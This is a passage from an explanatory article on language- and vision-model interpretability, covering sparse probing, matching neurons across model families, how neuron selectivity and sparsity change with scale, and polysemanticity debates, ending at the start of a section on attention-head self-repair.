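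Gurnee and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a feature from a layer's activations. In sparse probing, each probe may use only *k* neurons. They started with 256 neurons, kept the ones with the largest weights, retrained the probe, and repeated this until only one neuron remained. If that neuron predicts the feature nearly as well as the 256 did, the feature has something close to a dedicated neuron. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds) and has a maximum of 1.

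Early layers mostly spread features over several neurons. In one layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, three neurons each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron reliably detected the phrase, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from other word pairs. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to only one feature, such as French text or Go code.

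On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but the average hides several patterns:

| As models grow | Typical features | Score of the best single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The feature gains its own neuron | Facts about people, some programming languages | Rises |
| Little changes | Parts of speech, compound words | Stays level |
| The feature divides into finer ones | Some simple properties of the text, perhaps including capitals | Falls |

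A feature might divide as models grow. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet, none of which would predict capitals in general very well. Gurnee and colleagues inferred this pattern from the scores and did not follow particular neurons as they divided. Some other features gained or lost a neuron that predicted them well from one size to the next, with no clear trend.

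Zeroing a single neuron that responded to French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. The effect was 40 times smaller in the largest model, but that model also has 43 times as many neurons. The result therefore doesn't show that the larger model would better tolerate losing the same share of its French neurons.

A probe can only find features that someone has thought of and labelled, and a neuron that scores highly for one feature may also respond to others. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the probe's data to affect the score.

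### Matching neurons between models

Another approach, which needs no list of features, is to look for neurons that are active on the same inputs in separately trained models. Such neurons probably reflect something in the data rather than an accident of training. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) found them in vision models with different designs and training tasks.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring neurons in language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. These neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to one letter of the alphabet, for example, and others to medical text. They also seem to contribute to the models' performance, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating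 such neurons significantly increased loss. Gurnee and colleagues compared only two sizes of GPT-2, so they left open how the number of recurring neurons depends on scale.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), by Amil Dravid, Yasaman Bahri, Alexei Efros and Yossi Gandelsman, took up that question with models of up to about 30 billion parameters. The team ran the same 10 million or so tokens through two models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match (mutual nearest neighbours). Here is how that works for two imaginary models with three neurons each:

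| Correlation | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A1 and B1 match. A2 resembles B1 almost as closely as A1 does, but it stays unmatched because B1 is already matched with A1. A3 and B3 match despite a correlation of only 0.3, because the rule has no minimum correlation.

The team used four families of language models: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5. They always paired models of about the same size from different families, such as Pythia-160M with OPT-125M and OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B. "Recurring" neurons are therefore those found across families at a given size. The experiment does not show which neurons of a small model recur in a large one.

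The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The exponents were in the same range for vision models, where the team matched image generators with image-recognition models of up to about 5 billion parameters. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to about 2 million, a fiftyfold difference. With an exponent of 0.6, a fiftyfold increase in neurons would multiply the number of matched neurons by about 10.5 (50^0.6) and reduce their share of all neurons to about 21% of what it was.

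| Exponent | Number of matched neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 7.1 | × 0.14 |
| 0.6 | × 10.5 | × 0.21 |
| 0.7 | × 15.5 | × 0.31 |

Suppose 4,000 of the small model's 40,000 neurons (10%) had matches, and the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6. The large model, with 2 million neurons, would then have about 42,000 matched neurons, or 2.1%. That would be 38,000 more matched neurons than in the small model, and about 1.9 million more unmatched ones.

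Larger models offer more candidates for matching, so the count might have risen by chance. To check, the team matched neurons in untrained networks and found few pairs and no steady growth with size. They also shuffled the text positions in one model of each pair, so that the correlations compared activity on different text, and found only about 20 to 100 matches at any size. When they loosened the rule to accept neurons among each other's several best matches, the count rose but the exponent stayed in a narrow range below 1.

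These checks make it very likely that the growth is real. The exact exponents are less certain. The power laws fit the counts almost perfectly, but several curves have only three points, and with so few points almost any steady rise looks straight on a logarithmic plot. The vision model DINOv3 didn't follow the pattern at all. The team suspects that its training constrains the intermediate layers in a way that its predecessor's did not.

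### Why the share might fall

The team explains the falling share with a model of limited capacity, related to the toy model of superposition. It ranks features by how much they help the network's predictions, and assumes that importance falls as a power of rank *r*:

> importance of feature r = 1 / r^β, with β above 1

Each feature also has an isolation score *s*, measured in the neuron where that feature stands out most. The score is the variance the feature contributes to that neuron's activity, divided by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. A score of 0 means no neuron isolates the feature, although the network can still represent it in a mixture.

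Making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. If later layers must read the feature from one noisy neuron, the reduction in uncertainty is proportional to log(1 + *s*), where *s* is the feature's score. Raising *s* from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10. The total benefit is the sum of these logarithms over all features, each multiplied by the feature's importance.

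Because the total variance of the network's neurons is limited, their isolation scores can add up to at most a constant times *N*, where *N* is the number of neurons.

As in the account by Scherlis and colleagues, the best way to spend the budget gives every isolated feature the same benefit from a little more isolation. That extra benefit is the feature's importance divided by 1 + *s*. Features below some cutoff rank *r*₀ are too unimportant to receive anything. At the cutoff itself *s* is zero, so the common level of benefit is 1/*r*₀^β. Setting the extra benefit for every isolated feature equal to this gives

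> s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

The sum of these scores is roughly proportional to *r*₀^β. It has to equal the budget, which is proportional to *N*, so *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β).

The model then assumes that two networks have the same important features but mix the rest differently. A neuron has a match only if one feature dominates it, meaning that *s* is above some threshold. The features above the threshold are a fixed fraction of those above the cutoff, so the number of matched neurons also grows as *N*^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

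The arithmetic is simplest with a β of 2. The table assumes a budget equal to the number of neurons and a matching threshold of 3.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features isolated at all | 78 | 780 |
| Features clean enough to match | 39 | 390 |
| Matched share of neurons | 0.39% | 0.039% |
| Isolation of the feature at rank 10 | 61 | 6,088 |
| Isolation of the feature at rank 200 | 0 | 14 |
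| Isolation of the feature at rank 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The larger network isolates more features than the smaller one, and it represents the features they both isolate much more cleanly. Features far down the ranking remain mixed, and larger networks represent more of them. The model therefore predicts that matched neurons will become more selective with scale, while the others, on average, will stay mixed or become more mixed. The team calls this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

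The falling share depends heavily on the unrealistic assumption that there is no limit to how clean one feature can become. As a result, the most important feature takes more than 60% of the budget in both networks in the table, and a single neuron would have to carry most of the variance available to the whole network. If each neuron's variance had a fixed ceiling, the surplus would go to features further down the list. The share of clean neurons would then stay constant as the network grew, as it did in the endless-list example based on the formula of Scherlis and colleagues.

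The model's exponent also depends on β, which nobody has measured independently, and any exponent below 1 can be matched by adjusting β. The team built synthetic networks with isolation scores taken from the theory, and their matching method recovered the predicted exponents. This shows that the method can detect such a pattern, but not that training produces it.

### Evidence that the groups diverge

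The prediction about selectivity is a better test because the team could check it separately from the counts. For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. Kurtosis on this measure is high when a neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens, such as years, and barely affects the rest. In Pythia, the average kurtosis of matched neurons rose with model size, while the average for unmatched neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same divergence.

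For vision models, the team showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As models grew, the share of neurons judged to have such a feature rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. Both trends appeared in the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 recognition models and in the image generators.

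To test whether GPT-5.4 was a competent judge, the team had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the five activating images came from just below the top 20, and the other five came from the bottom half of the neuron's range. As in the human test by Zimmermann and colleagues, success therefore provides little evidence about a neuron's moderate responses.

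Matched neurons also shifted towards specialized material as model size increased. The team collected the 20 passages that most activated each matched Pythia neuron, then scored each type of document by dividing its share of those passages by its share of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. Code makes up about 12% of the Pile tokens in the test, so it would score 2 if it made up 24% of the passages. In larger models, code and mathematics scored higher, while general prose and conversation scored lower. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such shift.

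All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the larger ones were trained on no more code than the smaller ones. The result fits Huang and colleagues' account, in which extra capacity goes to rarer features. The mathematics result is narrow because all the text in that category comes from one set of exercises, DM Mathematics, which makes up about 3% of the tokens.

### Finding JavaScript with one neuron

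The team also tested whether a single matched neuron was specialized enough to be useful. They chose two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, one matched and one unmatched, that both appeared to respond to JavaScript in the Pile. They used each neuron to search CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages, in which JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens. For each neuron, they ranked the functions by its average activation and took the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection.

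Next, they trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each selection and tested it on new JavaScript. Perplexity, in the last column, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training text selected by | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity on new JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
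| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| The correct labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron was almost as good as the correct labels for finding JavaScript, but the unmatched one barely beat random choice. Two of the three example functions shown from the unmatched neuron's selection were in PHP, another web programming language. Yet both neurons had looked like JavaScript neurons when the team examined the 20 passages in the Pile that activated each one most strongly. Strong activations alone are therefore poor evidence that a neuron does only one thing, whether a person or a program examines them.

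The experiment compared only one neuron of each kind, and the team had picked the matched neuron because it activated strongly on JavaScript passages. The result therefore shows how selective a matched neuron can be, but not how selective matched neurons usually are. The experiment also used neurons from only one size of Pythia, so it doesn't show whether a smaller model lacks such a neuron.

### What one-to-one matching can miss

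Matching neurons one to one works poorly when models contain near-duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many they found in GPT-2, including 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. Few were exact copies. Near-duplicates might average out one another's errors, or they might respond alike to common features but differently to rare ones.

Suppose two models each have ten near-duplicate neurons for the same feature. If the correlations between them differ only by independent chance, about five neurons in each model will have a mutual best match in the other. But if one neuron in each model is cleaner than its duplicates, all ten neurons in one model will have the same best match in the other, leaving only one mutual pair. A model could therefore have ten clean neurons for a feature, with only one to about five of them counted. If larger models have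 more duplicates per feature, the share of matched neurons will fall even if the share of clean ones does not. Duplicates probably don't explain the whole decline, because the exponent changed little under the looser matching rule, but that rule would still miss many neurons in large groups.

Features that divide cause a similar problem. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. They suggested that one network might use six units to cover a range of face features while another used five, which would leave one unit without a good partner. In the first layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, compared with 92% in the fourth. Yet in the first two layers, a weighted sum of a few units in one network could often predict a unit in the other. This failed in later layers, for reasons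 they could not fully explain. If Pythia and OPT divide capital letters into different finer categories, there may be no matches among the resulting neurons, even if all of them are specialized.

The matching rule can even affect whether the number of recurring neurons rises or falls with model size. In the GPT-2 experiments, a neuron counted as recurring if its best correlations with neurons in the other models averaged more than 0.5 above a random baseline, and several neurons could share one counterpart. By that rule, 4.16% of neurons (about 1,500) recurred in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.23% (about 1,200) in GPT-2 medium, which has 2.7 times as many neurons. Size may not be the reason for the drop, because the share was only 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small. Applying both rules to the same pairs of models, over a wide range of sizes, would show how much the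 power law depends on the matching rule.

### Whether the unmatched neurons are mixed

There is stronger evidence of selectivity for neurons that recur across models than for those that don't. In the GPT-2 experiments, recurring neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as you'd expect of neurons that detect one specific thing, while the activity of the others usually followed a roughly bell-shaped curve. Measuring activity uses the neurons' inputs instead of their effects on the vocabulary, so this result independently supports the link between recurrence and selectivity, although only in small models.

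Vocabulary kurtosis is a weaker guide to what the unmatched neurons do. A neuron in an early layer might respond only to French and pass that information to later neurons without directly favouring any token. Its kurtosis would be low even though it is specialized. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with clear effects on specific tokens became common only in the second half of GPT-2 medium, so a group's average kurtosis depends partly on which layers its neurons come from. The 2026 team found no consistent shift in the depth of matched neurons as models grew, so depth is unlikely to explain the whole trend, but comparing matched and unmatched neurons within the same layer would be a cleaner test.

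GPT-5.4's judgments of whether a neuron has one job depend on how broad a single feature can be. The team notes that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one job if the category is mammals, but two if each species is its own category. The same problem arises with Cammarata's coarse vision neurons. A stricter judge could find a smaller share of neurons with one job at every model size.

A neuron can also go unmatched because it would not be useful in the other model. A neuron for Chinese text in Qwen2.5 might have no counterpart in OPT, whose training text was mainly English, and even if it did, the team would be unlikely to find it using the Pile, which is also mostly English. The falling share of matched neurons therefore shows that neurons common to two model families make up a smaller share of larger models. Researchers would have to examine the unmatched neurons directly to find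 out how many of them serve a single function.

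## How many neurons a language model needs for each token

Matching neurons across models doesn't show what the unmatched neurons do. The first researchers to examine language-model neurons one at a time could interpret very few of them. Cammarata cites two studies from 2023. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, Bills and colleagues counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

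### Idle neurons and single-word neurons in OPT

Many neurons in large models also appeared to be unused. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use a ReLU, so each one is either active or outputs exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on this text. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models generally had a larger share of dead neurons, and their other neurons were active less often.

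Voita and colleagues could not tell whether a neuron that stayed at zero for 20 million tokens was useless surplus capacity or an extreme specialist that responds to something too rare to appear in those tokens.

Many of the live neurons in the early layers responded to only a few tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity, and it was active at least 95% of the time when those tokens appeared. One neuron detected "school" and its variants, such as "Schools" and "schooling". Larger models had more token detectors. The largest had 5,351, or about 0.2% of its about 2.4 million neurons.

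Few of the token-detecting neurons duplicated one another. Each layer of the largest model detected at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it did not. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent a limited number of words and short phrases, so a model with more neurons can give more of them a neuron each, while later layers represent too many concepts for this to be possible.

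### Gated neurons and their poles

In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in current language models are much easier to interpret than the 2023 results suggested. If they are right, researchers could study a model's neurons directly. Otherwise, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, they first have to transform the neurons' activity into a more interpretable form, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

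Most current language models have gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of their inputs and multiply them:

> activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The gate therefore controls how much of the other sum gets through:

| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
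| −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A strong negative activation adds the vector in the opposite direction, so it can serve a different function from a positive one. Cammarata calls the two signs of a neuron's activation its poles.

A neuron's two poles can respond to quite different things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose negative pole responds to plural subjects in English, such as "they". Its positive pole responds, less cleanly, to what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. This neuron has two jobs if we count by neuron, but only one per pole.

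From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so that remainder would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

He warns that these percentages depend on what the auditor counts as one job rather than two, and on how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activity looked unrelated to ships until he noticed that the next word was often "boat". His tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. The increase from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects different tools and definitions as well as different models, so it can't show how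 readability changes with size.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others made a measurement that depends less on judgment. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In this model, the chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer.

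For each token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations in each layer and set the other 3,776 to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8.

The test measures how many neurons a model uses for each token, and the set changes from token to token, so the result doesn't mean an engineer could permanently delete 92.2% of them. In a layer of 100 neurons, for example, 20 tokens could each need a different five, with no overlap, and every neuron would then be essential to one of the tokens.

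Fewer than 320 neurons might also be enough if they were chosen by more than activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 3 changes the stream more than one with an activation of 4 and a vector of length 1, but ranking by activation puts it lower. But an average rise of 2.9% could hide serious damage on a few tokens, possibly those that depend on rare specialist neurons.

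### Neurons per token in 23 models

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures all come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. The group measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

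The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four dense families, but the number rose:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | × 20.5 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | × 6.1 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | × 2.3 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | × 1.4 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. These figures are consistent with one another:

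> 14,000 / 0.379 ≈ 37,000 neurons in the smallest model
>
> 286,000 / 0.215 ≈ 1,330,000 neurons in the largest
>
> 36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20.4

The difference between 20.4 and the table's 20.5 comes from rounding. The four increases aren't comparable because the Gemma models cover a 100-fold range in parameter count and the Granite models only a fourfold range.

Some of the increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number of neurons needed per layer rose only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The residual stream widened from 640 to 5,376 dimensions. For each token, both models therefore needed about as many neurons per layer as their residual stream has dimensions. inneratom-ai compared two Granite mixture-of-experts models and found that the larger one needed more neurons mostly because it has more layers.

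The fixed percentage limit is slightly stricter for large models. A 2.9% limit allows a small model's loss to rise by about 0.10 from 3.5, but a large model's loss to rise by only about 0.07 from 2.5. Allowing the same absolute increase for every model would probably reduce the growth in the number of neurons needed, but it is unlikely to eliminate a 20-fold increase.

The extra neurons might also be why the larger model predicts better. If a larger model represents more information about a passage, it needs more neurons to do so, and each could still have one clear function. Explaining a prediction takes more work when more neurons are needed, but the increase isn't evidence that individual neurons have mixed functions.

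The group published these results in its first post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and gives more detail in a paper on its own website. The group asked for criticism, particularly from Goodfire, and plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure. The models are public, so other researchers could repeat the measurements.

### The shared expert and the router

inneratom-ai also disputes how sparse Goodfire's own model is. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, whatever the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. If the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. That figure fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, the average size of the chosen experts if there are eight of them:

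> (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 832 / 4,608 ≈ 18%

But keeping the whole shared expert is wasteful, since many of its neurons may be only weakly active. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, to stay within the same limit. That is about 1.5 times Goodfire's figure, but still a much smaller share than in any of the Gemma 3 models.

The other criticism is that a router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a neuron would respond to both French text and computer code, but the router sends its expert only French, anyone examining the neuron on those tokens would conclude that it detects French. Inneratom-ai found that expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective only when measured on the tokens the router sent them.

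To check this, the group sorted the same tokens into clusters with k-means, which groups similar items. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective on these clusters as on the router's groups. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from how the tokens were sorted, not from the neurons themselves.

Because the router is part of the model, "detects French" could still accurately describe the job of a neuron that might respond to code but never receives it. The description would then apply to the neuron and router together, though, and wouldn't support the claim that neurons in dense models are equally selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the result may differ because the router's choice depends much less on which token it is sorting.

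### Whether each neuron has one meaning

People on both sides of this dispute talk about clean or readable neurons, but they are arguing about three separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Each token needs few neurons | Predictions get much worse when only the strongest neurons remain |
| Each neuron has one meaning | A neuron does unrelated jobs on different inputs |
| Each meaning has one neuron | Several neurons must change before the model loses a fact |

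In the four-neuron toy layer described earlier, unit C responds to numbers and poetry, so it is silent on most text but has two meanings. Units A and B both respond only to French, so each has one meaning, but they are redundant. Sparse activity doesn't rule out superposition, since the toy model of superposition packs features together most readily when they are rarely active.

Tigges and colleagues tested the claim that each neuron has one meaning by tracing which components activate a neuron and which ones use its output. They grouped the occasions when a neuron was active into modes, each with similar connections. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare tornado mode. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

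They then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested whether another model, the judge, could use it to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text. The judge did so with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to what the neuron responds to. For a Colorado neuron, passages about neighbouring states would be harder. In a more demanding test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation on each token in the range where it is strongly active. Substituting these estimates for the neuron's real output repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

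The number of neurons a model needs for each token also depends on whether researchers examine a neuron's inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker and one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention John.

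Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read each neuron's contribution with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what an intermediate vector represents from its effects on later parts of the model, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, so the readings aren't always reliable.

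A neuron's design also makes its outputs look more uniform than its inputs. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars can still only add one fixed vector, or its negative, to the residual stream. The 1% figure therefore shows that this vector rarely expresses two unrelated concepts at once, but the neuron may still respond to several kinds of input.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron can therefore be a useful detector even if its description is imperfect.

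### One word with two meanings

The John neuron raises the question of whether a word counts as one meaning. A neuron that responded to "bank" as both a lender and a riverside would be polysemantic by standard measures. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that such a neuron may simply detect the word "bank". In that case, its mixed inputs aren't evidence that the model has compressed two concepts into one neuron.

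They separated the two explanations by comparing neuron activity on four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different words | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

Ait Hou and Hwa compared the neuron activity produced by synonyms with that produced by one word used in different senses, such as the two senses of "bank". They tested 407 words in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, activity was more similar for the same word than for synonyms, as would be expected if neurons mostly represented word forms rather than meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

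They divide the gap between these two figures by the gap between the most and least similar conditions. A ratio above zero means that word form contributes more to the overlap than meaning does, and a ratio of 1 means that word form accounts for all of it. The ratio was 0.45 in LLaMA-2-70B. It generally fell with depth, from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, as you'd expect if later layers work out which meaning applies.

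In the first layer, the ratio also rose with size across three Pythia models, from 0.84 at 1 billion parameters to 0.91 at 12 billion. Most of that rise was already present in the vectors that represent tokens before any neuron acts on them, for which the ratio rose from 0.82 to 0.89. A researcher who compared polysemanticity across these models without controlling for word form could therefore mistake a change in the token vectors for a change in the neurons.

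Ait Hou and Hwa found that about 57% of the input pairs that made neurons look polysemantic shared a word form. They deliberately chose words with several meanings, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary text. When they corrected the scores of individual GPT-2 neurons, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic lost that label. The correction is conservative because it considers only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word. A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" may also respond to many unrelated words, in which case removing one overlap doesn't make it monosemantic.

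Neurons that distinguish between senses of a word made up less than 1% of each layer in the four smallest models tested. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating the same number of other neurons. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. This weaker effect could reflect greater redundancy, or it could arise because the experimenters ablated about 50 neurons at a time from layers of roughly 3,000 to 20,000, which is a smaller share of the layer in larger models.

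### Facts and tasks that use many neurons

Even if every neuron has one meaning, a fact may depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still interpretable even though it was spread across them.

Arora and colleagues at the AI research lab Transluce measured how many neurons a simple grammatical task requires. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the verb that agrees with the subject after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which takes "have" rather than "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference, the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. They then kept the top-ranked neurons and replaced the activity of each remaining neuron with its average.

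They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

> faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with all the neurons ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those 200 nearly eliminated the model's preference for the right verb. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice, so the number of distinct neurons could be lower.

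These circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Some earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the numbers in the vector that a neuron layer adds to the stream. Each of those numbers mixes the outputs of many neurons, and circuits built from them needed about 100 times as many units. Arora and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

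The counts of 200 neurons for the verb circuit and 286,000 per token for the largest Gemma 3 model come from tests with different requirements. The verb circuit only has to preserve the model's preference between two forms of a verb. The average activity of the other neurons supplies whatever the test sentences have in common, including the expectation that a verb comes next. The keep-the-strongest test zeroes all but the strongest neurons, which have to preserve the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary on ordinary text.

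Tasks that require more knowledge also involve more neurons. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions they tried. A single neuron in a circuit of hundreds can therefore have a large, understandable effect. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

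### Whether neurons need superposition

Readable neurons would be surprising if a neuron layer had to store far more features than it has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in these neurons. She gives four reasons:

- Superposition in both places would cause too much interference.
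- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the errors from interference would probably cost more than it saved.
- A method that splits a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the neuron layers than there are neurons.

The residual stream plausibly needs compression, since far more neurons write to it in a deep transformer than it has dimensions. Finding fewer components than neurons is weaker evidence, since a method that missed rare components could produce the same result. Linsefors limits her argument to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere.

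*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a recent paper in the Transformer Circuits series, takes the opposing view that neurons are polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context.

Linsefors also discusses how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without superposition. Facts could share neurons that represent general concepts. If each fact used three of 1,000 concept neurons, there would be about 166 million possible combinations, although facts that were active together could still be confused. Each neuron would keep one meaning, even though no fact would have its own neuron. However, if each fact counts as a separate feature, the layer would represent more features than it has neurons, which could be superposition by the usual definition.

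## Removing attention heads from language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters

A transformer has far fewer attention heads than neurons, so researchers can remove heads one at a time and see how the others respond. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. When researchers remove some of them, the rest of the model often partly compensates.

### How a model picks the right name

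Much of the work on this self-repair uses a single task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does this. The model has to find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. On average, its score (logit) for the right name is 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

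Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads. Three groups act on the final scores:

| Heads | In the intact model | After removal of the name movers |
|---|---|---|
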